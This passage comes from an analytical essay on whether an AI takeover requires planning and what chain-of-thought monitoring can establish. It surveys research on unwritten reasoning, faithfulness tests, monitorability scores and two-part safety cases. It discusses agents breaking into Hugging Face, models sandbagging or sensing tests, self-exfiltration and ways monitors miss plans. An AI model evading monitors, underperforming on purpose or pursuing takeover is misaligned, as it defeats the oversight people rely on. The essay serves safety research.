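| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% | 15 sec |

The Tower of London is a standard psychological test of planning in which a person rearranges coloured balls on pegs in as few moves as possible. Astra's horizon was far below 15 minutes on this test and on chess, both of which require thinking several moves ahead. The overall figure of 15 to 40 minutes also includes tasks that a person does slowly but a model may do largely from memory or by recognizing a pattern, so it does not mean that Astra can do 15 to 40 minutes of unwritten planning.

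However, these tests may miss some of what Astra can do with text that contains no reasoning. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each competition maths question, Astra's accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points, even though the numbers were irrelevant to the problems. Presumably they helped because the network computes something at every token, so the extra tokens allowed more parallel computation. They did not help on every benchmark, and Astra did worse on some numerical questions about strategy when given a short run of filler.

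### From short problems to long plans among people

None of these experiments tested anything like a plan to take over, which would involve many actions that training had never rewarded and that people would respond to.

The Sokoban result is the least informative about such a plan. It shows that a network can plan without text, but the network learned to do so by playing one game over and over, and nothing on the board moves unless the player pushes it. The rhyming experiments involve targets only a few words away. However, Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for different tasks, and they think models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with whatever is common in training. If this is also true of larger models, unwritten planning should be weakest in unfamiliar situations, and a takeover would be very unfamiliar. But they could trace these mechanisms only in models with up to 14 billion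 parameters.

*The Depth Ceiling* is more relevant because it measures how many dependent steps a model can manage, but a star graph is much simpler than a plan that involves other people. With ten branches of seven nodes each, there are only ten routes to consider, and every step uses the same operation. If an agent is negotiating with someone and each of them has three options at every turn, there are 9^5 = 59,049 possible sequences after five rounds. Skilled negotiators don't work through them all, and a model wouldn't have to either, but it would need good judgement about which ones mattered.

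The Astra tests measure some of the abilities this would take. Chess puzzles require anticipating an opponent's replies. On a set of Sally–Anne problems, which test whether someone can track another person's false beliefs, Astra got 99 per cent and GPT-5.5 got 59 per cent. So Astra can make at least some predictions about other minds without writing them down. But these are short problems with known answers, and success on them is weak evidence that a model could predict how a government or a company would react over several months.

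People who discussed the Astra estimate disagreed about how worrying it is. One participant argued that even four minutes is long enough for a person to wonder whether to escape and to think of harmless-looking ways to investigate. Another thought that 15 to 60 minutes was too short for real long-term planning or for evading good monitors, if AI companies were reasonably competent. Both could be right, since a model might be able to choose a deceptive next step without writing anything down but still need to write to work out a whole campaign.

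The first participant added that a model could repeat its unwritten thinking any number of times during a long task. The horizon tests don't measure this, because each test ends after one answer. An agent could make a short unwritten plan before each of a thousand actions. Those plans would add up to a long one only if something carried the purpose and progress from each action to the next. This could be the agent's notes, its stored activations, or a disposition in the weights that led it to the same aim every time.

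The agent would also have to find out how people had responded. In most scaffolds, this information arrives as text, such as an email or command output, and may force the agent to abandon its plan. The database agent, for instance, could have thought silently for an hour without discovering its mistake about recovery time, but its rehearsal revealed the mistake in the text.

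## Whether written planning satisfies the premise

The planning premise doesn't specify where in a system the prediction must happen. Planning spread across a model, a chain of thought and a test copy of a database can satisfy it, if the text actually helps determine the action.

### Whether the location matters

A comparison written in a file can guide an agent's actions as well as one held in activations, if the agent reads and acts on it. Someone who works out a route on paper has planned it, even if they could not have held it all in their head. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* similarly treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps a model with tasks that need memory or planning.

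The early focus on weights reflected what researchers expected agents to be like. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak recalls that ten years earlier people expected agents to reason in vectors, where nobody could see their goals, beliefs or plans. He says it was far from clear that agents would reason in language.

One objection is that every written step depends on an unwritten one. The database agent wrote that a live switch had a 20 per cent chance of failing, but the estimate came from the network's weights. On this view, the text only stores results, and the prediction happens inside the network, where early theorists looked for it.

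The objection is right about individual estimates, but it doesn't make an inspection of the weights any more reassuring. The system meets the premise if the weights already predict the consequences of actions, and the system as a whole still meets it if they supply only fragments that the text connects into a plan. The objection does show that a written plan is only as good as its estimates, and that a reader often can't see where those came from.

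A more serious objection is that the text might justify a choice the model had already made. The agent could have chosen the live switch before writing anything, then filled in a table that favoured it. Many researchers have tested for this.

A written plan counts as the kind of planning the argument needs if it meets four conditions:

1. **Prediction:** it states what would happen if the agent took a particular action.
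2. **Comparison:** it judges actions by those predicted outcomes.
3. **Causation:** the written comparison affects what the agent does.
4. **Novelty:** all of this still works in situations unlike those in training.

The premise itself requires only prediction. The requirements of comparison and causation come from the claim that something must select the steps of a takeover by their consequences. Novelty matters because habit could handle a familiar situation.

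### Prediction

Language models write sentences in the form of predictions, and some are accurate enough to support valid plans of more than 200 steps in puzzles with fixed rules. But a sentence can have the form of a prediction without depending on the facts of the case. For example, a model might write "recovery will take 15 minutes" because people often write such things about databases.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) sets a strict standard for counterfactuals, which are predictions of what would have happened in a particular episode if one decision had been different. The model must infer the hidden facts of that episode and hold them fixed while it changes the decision. Otherwise the answer is "only conditional generation with causal language attached". Suppose the agent moved the database on a night when the connection was unusually slow, and someone asks how long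 stop and copy would have taken. The model should base its answer on the connection speed that night rather than the usual speed.

An agent deciding what to do next doesn't have to meet the full standard, because the episode hasn't happened yet. But it must hold the background fixed when it compares two actions, which is hard if the background includes other people.

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with records of human games of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect at once. The models had to predict the next board position from either everyone's orders or only one player's.

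| Share of boards predicted exactly | Everyone's orders known | One player's orders known |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol, an OpenAI model | 40.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training on game records | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Simple rule: every known order succeeds and nothing else happens | 51.1% | 7.7% |

When GPT-6-Sol didn't know the other players' orders, it did no better than a rule that ignored those players. More training data and larger models helped little when the players' moves affected each other. The test is strict because one misplaced army makes the whole board wrong, and the models had to output only the board. When Ni and colleagues asked GPT-6-Sol to also predict the other players' behaviour, its score rose to 11.9 per cent, so writing down more of the prediction helped somewhat.

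A takeover would depend heavily on how other people reacted, so this weakness is evidence that current models would plan one badly. But inaccurate predictions are still predictions, and the premise doesn't include a standard of accuracy.

### Comparison

Text makes it easy to compare options. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for agents, describes two ways an agent can use a world model before acting. It can simulate several candidate actions and choose between the results, as the program did in Reasoning via Planning. Or it can propose a single action, check it with the world model, and reject or revise it if the predicted result looks bad. The second method involves only minimal comparison, because the agent compares the predicted outcome with a standard and may never learn that a better action was available.

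*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) describes agents that could call a simulator before acting. Many were reluctant to use it, and those that did often simulated only one outcome, ignored the simulation in favour of their own confident reasoning, or failed to look at the alternatives. Some of the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face likewise did little reasoning beyond noting that other agents were doing it.

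A scaffold that prompts a model to deliberate doesn't guarantee that it will. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues note that people credit prompting methods and agent loops with deliberation and means–ends reasoning, but they found little evidence that these methods gave the older models they tested any competence at planning.

Comparing more options can also make an agent overconfident. Ni and colleagues let an agent choose among up to ten sets of orders in Diplomacy, using a trained model's predictions to pick the best. When the model was given the other players' orders, the agent gained more territory as it considered more options, and with ten it did nearly as well as if it had used the real rules. Without that information, the agent gained almost nothing, although the predicted gain kept rising. This is what one would expect from noisy predictions, because if ten options are equally good,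 the one with the highest predicted value has the most optimistic error.

The best examples of written planning meet the comparison condition. The ExploitGym agent, for instance, weighed a 5 per cent chance of benefit against a 20 per cent risk and dropped its experiment. But a long chain of thought may not contain a comparison, so an investigator has to look for one in each case.

### Causation

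Written reasoning is computation if the final choice depends on it, and rationalization if the choice was already fixed and the text only justifies it. Both can occur in the same chain of thought, and the text can look the same in either case.

#### Early tests

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short, paraphrased it, inserted mistakes or replaced it with filler, and checked whether the answer changed. According to *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026), these edits sometimes changed the answer and sometimes didn't, and the tests covered only a few sets of multiple-choice questions.

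If editing the written reasoning changes the answer, the answer depended on the text, but an unchanged answer is ambiguous. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that the researchers learned little about what a single step did by altering it. They attribute this to redundancy, because a model that loses an important step can often recover the answer from the others.

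Miles Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), changed the question rather than the reasoning. They compared similar questions that differed in a feature that pushed the model towards one answer, such as a mention that a professor favours option A. A later essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains that because the feature changed the answers but none of the chains of thought mentioned it, it must have affected the answers by a route the text didn't describe.

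In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models. They put hints into problems and checked how often a model that used a hint mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The models seemed to mention the hints less often on harder questions. Anthropic has since said that Claude Opus 4 uses such hints much less often than its earlier models did, so this test is less informative about newer systems.

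*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that these studies treat omission as misrepresentation. A network does a lot of computation in parallel, and no step-by-step account could include all of it.

The distinction matters for the planning premise. Suppose a manager's email had nudged the database agent towards the live switch, and the agent's reasoning never mentioned the email. The reasoning would be an incomplete account of the choice, but the downtimes written in it could still have determined that choice. Hint tests measure whether the text reveals every influence on a choice. Researchers have to change the text to find out whether it is itself an influence.

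#### Tasks that need the reasoning

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their models didn't need to reason to use the hints. In his talk, Korbak says that results like these make models look less faithful than they are, because researchers focus too much on tasks where the chain of thought isn't necessary and can be just a performance.

METR tested the alternative in August 2025 by giving models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect this.

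METR's result concerns clues that were difficult to use, so it does not conflict with the finding that models were less forthcoming on harder questions. That finding concerns the difficulty of the question, and a hint that gives away the answer to a difficult physics question is still easy to use.

Long plans resemble METR's harder cases, because a model that can't hold the whole comparison in its activations has to use the text. The database comparison is different because it involves only three options and simple arithmetic, which a strong model might do without writing anything. The table could therefore be the basis of the choice or a justification for a choice already made, and reading it more carefully wouldn't show which.

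#### Which steps affect the answer

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where a model settles on an answer. They cut off each chain of thought after each sentence in turn, made the model answer immediately, and recorded its confidence. They included only problems where the reasoning had clearly helped.

The models' confidence in their answers usually jumped at a single sentence. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump on a set of maths problems was typically 4.6 times the next largest. This model settled on its answer after 43 to 68 per cent of the text, depending on the type of problem, and Google's Gemma 4 did so after 13 to 23 per cent. The models kept writing after that point and often appeared to recheck their work, but this later text had little effect on the answer.

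Scalena and colleagues also tested this by altering 20 per cent of the numbers in part of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on hard maths problems. The model kept its answer in 61 per cent of runs when the altered numbers came before the jump, and in 95 per cent when they came after it. The comparison is a little unequal, because in the second case the model could still read the earlier reasoning intact.

The text before the jump helped the model work out its answer. In some chains of thought, the model became confident in one answer and then switched to another before the jump, and these chains were more than twice as long as the rest. The finding about rechecking is easy to exaggerate. If a recheck had found a mistake and changed the answer, the model would have settled later, so the text after that point consists mostly of checks that found nothing.

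One part of a written plan can therefore cause the action while another part has no effect on it. The database agent might choose a method based on its downtime estimates and then add a paragraph of second thoughts that could not have changed that choice.

#### Changing the text or the activations

Editing a reasoning step can also make the text look more influential than it was, because the model may reread the altered text and follow it even though it would normally have reached its answer another way. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tried to measure this effect in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* Their problems were chains of two to six lookups among invented names, and the model had to write down each name it found.

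The researchers ran the model on a second version of each problem with one fact changed. They took the activations from the place where the model wrote the affected name in that run, copied them into the original run, and checked whether the final answer changed to the one the second version implied. It did in 76.9 per cent of cases for Qwen3-4B, compared with about 11 per cent when they put the activations in a random place. When they edited the written name instead, the answer changed in 88.2 per cent of cases.

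Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the steps matter. They may be right, but their swap sometimes cut off part of a longer name, which could have lowered the swap's score. Either way, most written steps affected the answer. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B was less consistent. Its rate fell from 68 per cent on two-step problems to 30 per cent on six-step problems, so its written steps mattered less as the problems got longer.

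#### Three ways for reasoning to go wrong

Liu and colleagues distinguish between three defects and propose a test for each.

| Defect | What happens | Test | Result if the defect is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc reasoning | The model settles on an answer first and then justifies it | Remove the reasoning | The answer stays about as likely |
| Encoded reasoning | The wording carries information in a code | Paraphrase the reasoning | The answer becomes less likely |
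| Internalized reasoning | The model computes while it writes, but the words don't express the computation | Substitute reasoning about an unrelated problem | The answer stays about as likely |

They turn each result into a score. For the first test, let p be the probability of the model's answer after its own reasoning, and q the probability of the same answer without it. The score is

(log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

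If p and q are both 90 per cent, the score is 0, and the reasoning made no difference. If q falls to 10 per cent, the score is about 0.91.

Liu and colleagues tried the tests on copies of a model, each trained to have one defect, and each test broadly picked out the right copy. The signal for encoded reasoning sometimes faded as training went on. These were also easy cases. For example, the researchers produced post-hoc reasoning by telling the model the answer in advance.

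The three defects affect the premise differently. In post-hoc reasoning, the written comparison didn't produce the choice, though something unwritten may have. Internalized reasoning could include planning, but it would happen in the activations. The networks that learned mazes from swapped search records may be an example, since they found good routes while writing records that were almost all invalid. In encoded reasoning, the text could contain a complete plan that determines the action. Such a system would meet the causation condition even though nobody could read the plan.

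#### From answers to actions

An agent also has to carry out the plan it wrote. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that an agent may state one plan and follow another, and that the task's outcome doesn't reveal the mismatch, because the agent might have succeeded from memory or by luck.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) describes an experiment much like the database example. An agent has to move log files into an archive without touching any that are locked. Occasional messages report that a file's lock has changed, but not whether the file is now locked, so the agent has to work this out from what happened earlier. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 22.8 per cent of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. When it reasoned before each command, about 2 per cent did.

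The reasoning helped because of its content, since a row of dots of the same length didn't help. Even an accurate table of which files were locked helped only partly, and the model often moved a file that the table listed as locked. So besides having the right facts in the text, the model needed something to connect them to its next command.

Mouseli and Moayedi then created pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. When the agent wrote its own reasoning for the locked version, it never moved the file. When they gave it the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, and a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, did so in 41 of 104. These numbers were almost the same as when the file really was unlocked. In those cases, the agents followed the reasoning even though the history showed that the file was locked.

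But when the researchers changed only the statements about the lock, the agent's move changed in just one pair. They suggest that the agent follows the conclusions and plan in its reasoning more than the individual facts. In a harder version, where the file's lock had changed since the start, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B.

#### Editing the database agent's plan

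A similar test could show whether the database agent's written comparison causes its choice. The agent changed to backup and replay after its rehearsal because recovering from a failed live switch would take 70 minutes, which exceeds the 60-minute limit. Suppose a researcher changes the predicted recovery time from 70 minutes back to 15. If the comparison causes the choice, the agent should return to the live switch.

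If it sticks with backup and replay, there are at least three possible explanations:

- The agent had already made its choice, and the comparison was a rationalization.
- The agent read the original result of the rehearsal, which is still in the scaffold's record.
- The agent read a later sentence, such as "the live switch breaks the limit", which the researcher forgot to change.

The edit to the lock statements may have failed for the last of these reasons, so the researcher should change the rehearsal result and everything the agent derived from it, then let the agent write its decision again.

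A better test would use several different numbers. The live switch takes 5 minutes if all goes well, so it stays within the limit only if recovery takes no more than 55 minutes. Backup and replay averages 22.5 minutes of downtime.

| Recovery time in the edited text | Worst case for the live switch | Average for the live switch | Choice that follows from the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 20 min | 8 min | Live switch |
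| 54 min | 59 min | 15.8 min | Live switch |
| 56 min | 61 min | 16.2 min | Backup and replay |
| 70 min | 75 min | 19 min | Backup and replay |

An agent that only takes "15 minutes" as a cue that the live switch is good might change its choice anywhere between 15 and 70 minutes. If it consistently changes between 54 and 56, it is almost certainly applying the limit to the predicted worst case. The researcher should also make edits that should have no effect, such as raising the average for stop and copy from 50.5 minutes to 52. If the choice changes after such an edit, the agent is reacting to the tampering.

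Even a perfect result would apply only to this decision, because the same agent could later write an equally tidy table to justify a choice it had already made.

### Novelty

Written planning has some advantages in unfamiliar situations. The best models can solve planning puzzles in which every name has been replaced with a random string, and an agent with tools can learn about something new by trying it. Learned predictions can also carry over to new settings. The models that Ni and colleagues trained on seven-player Diplomacy still predicted boards better than the simple rule did when tested on a two-player version.

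However, planning requires predicting the effects of actions that nobody has taken, and the models did this badly. Ni and colleagues changed one player's orders and used the game's rules to calculate what difference this would have made. When the change made no difference, GPT-6-Sol still predicted a different board 40 per cent of the time, and the trained Qwen3-8B did so about 60 per cent of the time. This may be partly because a model imagines the other players acting differently under the new orders than under the original ones, then attributes the whole difference to the change in orders. The strict standard for counterfactuals rules out this error.

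Written notes can also make an agent slower to notice that the world has changed. In one of Mouseli and Moayedi's tests, the agent had a note, correct when written, that a file was unlocked, and then received a message that the file's lock had changed. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases, but in only 10 when the researchers removed its old notes. With the notes and fresh reasoning, it moved the file in 21 cases. A takeover would last much longer than this task, and the people resisting it would try to make the plan outdated.

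Novelty is the condition with the weakest evidence. Measuring exactly how much a test differs from the training data requires knowing what was in those data, and a takeover would be further from them than any puzzle. An agent couldn't rehearse a whole takeover on a copy of the world. It could rehearse parts, such as breaking into a particular kind of computer, but those would be much less novel than the whole.

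### Planning towards a goal or predicting a planner

Even when a system meets all four conditions, people disagree about whether its looking ahead shows that it has goals. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that training a model to predict text encourages it to think about the future, because this can improve its next prediction. For example, working out where a chess game is going helps to predict the next move.

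The rhyming experiments could be read in the same way. A model that has "rabbit" ready at the start of a line may be predicting how a poet would end it. Some researchers are therefore unconvinced by evidence of planning ahead, which may show only that the model is good at prediction. One reply is that prediction involves something like agency, because a predictor with limited time has to choose which possibilities to work out, and it predicts better if it chooses well.

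The pure-prediction reading fits a reasoning model less well than a model trained only to imitate text, because developers have also rewarded the reasoning model for getting results. Whether a model is only predicting text matters less in practice when a scaffold runs the commands it writes. If the model predicts what a power-seeking agent would write next, the effect on other people's computers is the same as if it had wanted power itself. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* accepts that a model trained to predict power-seeking agents might behave like one.

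The dispute matters more for predicting what a system would do if its first plan failed. *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, a published discussion, proposes that something represents a goal when describing the outcome is simpler than listing all the constraints on the way there. To apply this standard to the database agent, a researcher could repeatedly block its chosen method and see what it tried next. If it kept finding new ways to keep downtime low, including ways that no administrator had ever used, the simplest description of its behaviour would be that it was minimizing downtime.

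The planning premise requires a system to predict consequences. A system that imitates a planner well enough to choose its actions by such predictions is making them, so the premise doesn't depend on whether the system is really planning or only imitating it.

### Objections to the premise

An AI system might cause a great deal of harm, and perhaps gain lasting control, without much planning. The discussion so far has not challenged the premise that takeover requires planning.

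#### Many small steps

Suppose thousands of companies use AI agents, and each agent tends to ask for a little more access whenever this would make its current task easier. Managers usually agree, because agents with more access get more done. The companies that refuse fall behind. After ten years, people may be unable to run these companies without the agents, though no agent predicted that outcome.

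This process selects actions by their consequences, as the argument for the premise requires. But it selects them by their actual consequences, after the event, as evolution does, so it needs no predictions about control. The premise's defenders can reply that such a process works only while people go along with it. If people began to withdraw access, agents that had merely learned to ask for more would not know how to stop them. That reply depends on people noticing in time and being willing to accept what they would lose by withdrawing access.

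Defenders could also fall back on Carlsmith's narrower definition of trying to take over, which requires a plan aimed at takeover. Gradual loss of control wouldn't count as an attempt under this definition, even though people would still have lost control.

#### Copied methods

Training data contain no successful AI takeover to copy, but they describe hacking, fraud, blackmail and coups. An agent might get a long way toward takeover by imitating these methods one after another, without comparing possible futures.

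An AI attempting a takeover would probably need some prediction to choose methods that fit together and to adapt them when people responded. But another system could do the predicting in advance. Ni and colleagues trained a model to play Diplomacy by copying the moves from 1,000 successful games that another model had simulated. It met its target in 43 per cent of games, compared with 47.5 per cent for a model that had copied real games. The model that simulated the games had sorted the good from the bad by their results, so the trained model could benefit from this without simulating anything when it played.

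If the premise requires the running agent to make the predictions, an agent that relies on predictions made by whatever produced its training data could take over without satisfying it. If "the system" includes whatever produced that data, the premise still holds, but inspecting the agent alone can't show that the system doesn't plan. A person could also supply the plan, but then it would be more natural to say that the person was taking over with the help of AI.

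#### Authority already granted

An AI system that already controls something important may need only one action to do serious damage. If it runs a power grid, a single wrong command could cause a blackout, and a misfiring habit could produce that command as easily as a plan could.

Korbak and colleagues say it is an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They think many probably do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as sabotage or an AI system secretly copying itself out of a company's computers. But they expect that some dangerous actions won't require reasoning, particularly as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks.

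A takeover, unlike a blackout, involves keeping control. To do that, a system would normally have to deal with the people trying to get control back, which seems to require planning. But the more authority people have already handed over, the less of this the system has to do. At the extreme, it could keep control just by failing to obey an instruction to hand it back, if nobody could enforce the instruction. The premise is therefore most plausible for a system that starts with little power and faces capable opposition.

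#### Weak planners

Language model agents are often bad at planning over the medium term and at recovering when a plan goes wrong. The first agents able to threaten humanity might share these weaknesses but make up for them by being very good at something else, such as finding flaws in software.

Agents could also make up for limited foresight by trying many times. If one attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts succeeds. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, and an early failure would probably make people more watchful. But an agent that can try often and with little effort still needs less foresight than one that gets a single chance.

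Weak planners are consistent with the premise because they do predict consequences, but they make it less reassuring. Hundreds of the agents in the ExploitGym test planned badly, spending days trying to fool a scorer that, as far as investigators could tell, didn't exist, but they still broke into Hugging Face.

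## What monitoring visible reasoning can and cannot establish

A monitor checks an AI system's text or actions for signs of misbehaviour. It is usually another language model, because AI systems write far more than people can read. If a takeover requires planning, and long plans have to pass through text, a monitor might catch one early. It would be even more useful if a monitor that found nothing could show that a system was safe. The argument for this would go as follows:

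1. A dangerous act requires a plan.
2. The system can't make the plan without writing it down.
3. A monitor that read the plan would recognize it.
4. So if monitors find no such plan in the text, the system isn't planning the act.

Step 1 applies the planning premise to a single act. Steps 2 and 3 could fail independently, since a model might plan without writing the plan down, and a monitor might read a plan and see nothing wrong with it.

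Finding a plan can be good evidence even if monitoring often fails. If an agent writes that it will copy itself to an outside server and then starts the transfer, investigators don't need a theory about what models can do without written reasoning. Finding no plan is reassuring only to the extent that a dangerous plan would have appeared in the visible reasoning.

### Necessity and habit

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between two reasons why a model's thinking may appear in its text. The model may need to write it down, because some tasks take too many dependent steps to do otherwise, or it may do so out of habit, because models tend to think out loud even when they don't have to.

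Some of the reasoning that monitors flag may be written out of habit rather than need. In an early experiment, OpenAI had GPT-4o monitor another model's reasoning and actions while that model learned to solve programming tasks, and GPT-4o was good at spotting cheating. Some ways of cheating take very little planning, so the model could probably have used them without mentioning them in its reasoning.

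A model's habit of writing out its thoughts can also reveal what it believes about its situation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests by Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI systems. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in 50.6 per cent of samples that it might be in a test. Suspecting a test takes little reasoning, so Astra could presumably do so without writing it down. Astra rarely misbehaved in Apollo's tests, but Apollo did not treat this as substantial evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere, because Astra so often suspected a test and Apollo had only three days.

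Monitoring that relies on a model's habit of writing out its reasoning covers more kinds of behaviour than monitoring that relies on its need to do so, but it is less dependable. A model can lose the habit without losing any ability, but it can lose the need only by getting better at reasoning without text. OpenAI says Astra seems both less inclined to write out its reasoning and less in need of doing so.

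### A safety case in two parts

Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, develops the argument from necessity into a safety case, which is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The easiest safety cases to make argue that the system isn't capable of causing one. Schulz expects this to stop being true of the best models, but thinks it may remain true of the same models without their chain of thought. He therefore proposes a case in two parts:

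1. Without its chain of thought, the model can't carry out the dangerous act.
2. If the model uses its chain of thought to work out how to carry out the act, a monitor will detect this.

His main example is a model that tries to copy itself out of its developer's computers. The developer would first test whether the model could do this without written reasoning, then whether it could think about escaping in its chain of thought without the monitor noticing.

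Schulz's case depends on the model being unable to work out the dangerous act without alerting the monitor. The model can still write irrelevant reasoning or do harmless computation in its activations, so the chain of thought need not be a complete or accurate account of its thinking. Schulz relies on a 2025 study by Emmons and colleagues, who found that models reported their reasoning steps faithfully when they needed the text to reach an answer.

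The first part is difficult to test. A model without a chain of thought may reason in its answer instead, which would make it seem better at unwritten thinking than it is. An agent could similarly keep a plan in its notes or commands. Tests can also make a model seem worse at unwritten thinking than it is. The model might do badly on purpose, or the test might leave out meaningless extra text, which can give a network more room to compute, as it did for Astra on maths problems.

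Astra makes the first part harder to defend. The UK AI Security Institute estimated Astra's time horizon on maths problems without chain-of-thought at more than eight times that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose horizon was 3.6 minutes. OpenAI also concluded from its own tests that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra deliberately underperforming. So when a model fails a test of what it can do without written reasoning, the failure is good evidence of inability only if there is a separate reason to think the model tried.

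For the second part, the developer must decide how much to help the model fool the monitor. Schulz argues that if the monitor is meant to stop a widely used model, the test should include every kind of help that a prompt could provide, because such a model may well come across published research on fooling monitors. The models that Emmons and colleagues tested could evade the monitor completely, but only after enough training aimed at doing so.

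Monitoring could instead support the claim that a model wouldn't choose to cause a catastrophe. It would then have to work only during testing before release, when people can read more of the text themselves and control what information the model has seen.

Schulz acknowledges that showing a model can't do one dangerous thing isn't a complete safety case. Any route to catastrophe that doesn't involve recognizable reasoning, such as a single wrong command to a power grid, needs a separate argument.

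### How researchers measure monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can tell a chosen fact about an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent is cheating. Monitorability depends on both the agent and the monitor. If an agent honestly describes its cheating in French, a monitor that can't read French will miss it.

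To score a monitor, researchers need to know the right answer, which is difficult when the question is why a model did something. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the work, counts 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They are of three kinds:

- Intervention tests change one thing, for example by adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
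- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires one of a few theorems. If the model gets the right answer, the monitor looks for evidence that it used one of them.
- Outcome tests use tasks where researchers can check some property of the result. If a programming task is impossible and the model's program still passes, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to find evidence of this.

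Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = share of true cases it flags × share of other cases it leaves alone

A monitor that guesses at random gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One that flags everything gets 1 × 0 = 0. One that is right 99 per cent of the time in both kinds of case gets 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98.

In intervention tests, researchers cannot tell which individual answers the hint influenced, so they calculate the minimum share. Suppose a model chooses option C 80 per cent of the time with a hint and 20 per cent without it. At most 20 of those 80 percentage points would have occurred without the hint, so it must have influenced at least (80 − 20) / 80 = 75 per cent of the C answers. If the monitor finds the hint's influence in the reasoning behind 60 per cent of the C answers, its detection rate is calculated as 60 / 75 = 80 per cent. To measure false alarms,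 the researchers also show the monitor reasoning from runs without the hint but tell it that there was one.

The researchers compared monitors that saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or everything. Monitors that read only the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions, and monitors that saw everything generally did best. Longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. Monitors that had only actions or short chains of thought often missed what they were looking for.

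Developers could therefore make a model's reasoning easier to monitor by using a smaller model that reasons at length. Such a model can often match a larger one that reasons briefly, though it uses more computing power overall. Researchers can also ask the model follow-up questions, such as whether it used the hint. This helped more when the monitor could read the reasoning the model wrote before replying than when it saw only the replies. OpenAI concludes that models are less forthcoming in their answers to users than in their chains of thought.

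These fairly good results had exceptions. Monitorability was very low on Scruples, a test for signs that a model is shaping its answer to please the user. Many other kinds of behaviour remain untested, and a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test.

### Rare misbehaviour and false alarms

A monitor can score well and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a company monitors a million runs, and the agent attempts sabotage in one of every 10,000. The monitor detects 90 per cent of these attempts and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other runs. It would then correctly flag 90 attempts and raise 9,999 false alarms.

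| | Sabotage | No sabotage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about 0.9 per cent. The monitor still scores about 0.89, which is its true positive rate (0.9) multiplied by its true negative rate (0.99). Guan and colleagues chose a score that does not depend on how common misbehaviour is, so that they could compare models that misbehave at different rates. A company that has to investigate the alarms also needs to know how many will be real.

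One solution is to have a second, more careful monitor check every alarm. Suppose it confirms 95 per cent of the real alarms and dismisses 99 per cent of the false ones. About 86 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain, so nearly half would be real. The monitors' combined score would be slightly lower, at about 0.85, because the second monitor would dismiss a few real alarms. The second monitor also couldn't catch the ten attempts that the first one missed.

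The bottom row of the table shows how much the absence of an alarm lowers the chance of sabotage. Before anyone reads a run, the chance that it contains sabotage is 1 in 10,000. If the monitor raises no alarm, the chance falls to about 1 in 99,000. If the monitor detected only 10 per cent of attempts, the chance would fall only to about 1 in 11,000, and the company would learn almost nothing from reading the text.

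Checking more runs doesn't necessarily help. If the monitor misses one attempt because it doesn't recognize a certain kind of plan, it will probably miss that kind of plan every time.

### What happened with Astra

OpenAI used the same set of tests on Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. OpenAI compared three kinds of monitor:

| What the monitor sees besides the task | How monitorable Astra is compared with Sol |
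|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Less at most lengths, though the gap narrows as the text gets longer |
| Actions and final answer | More |
| Chain of thought and actions | Less at most lengths |

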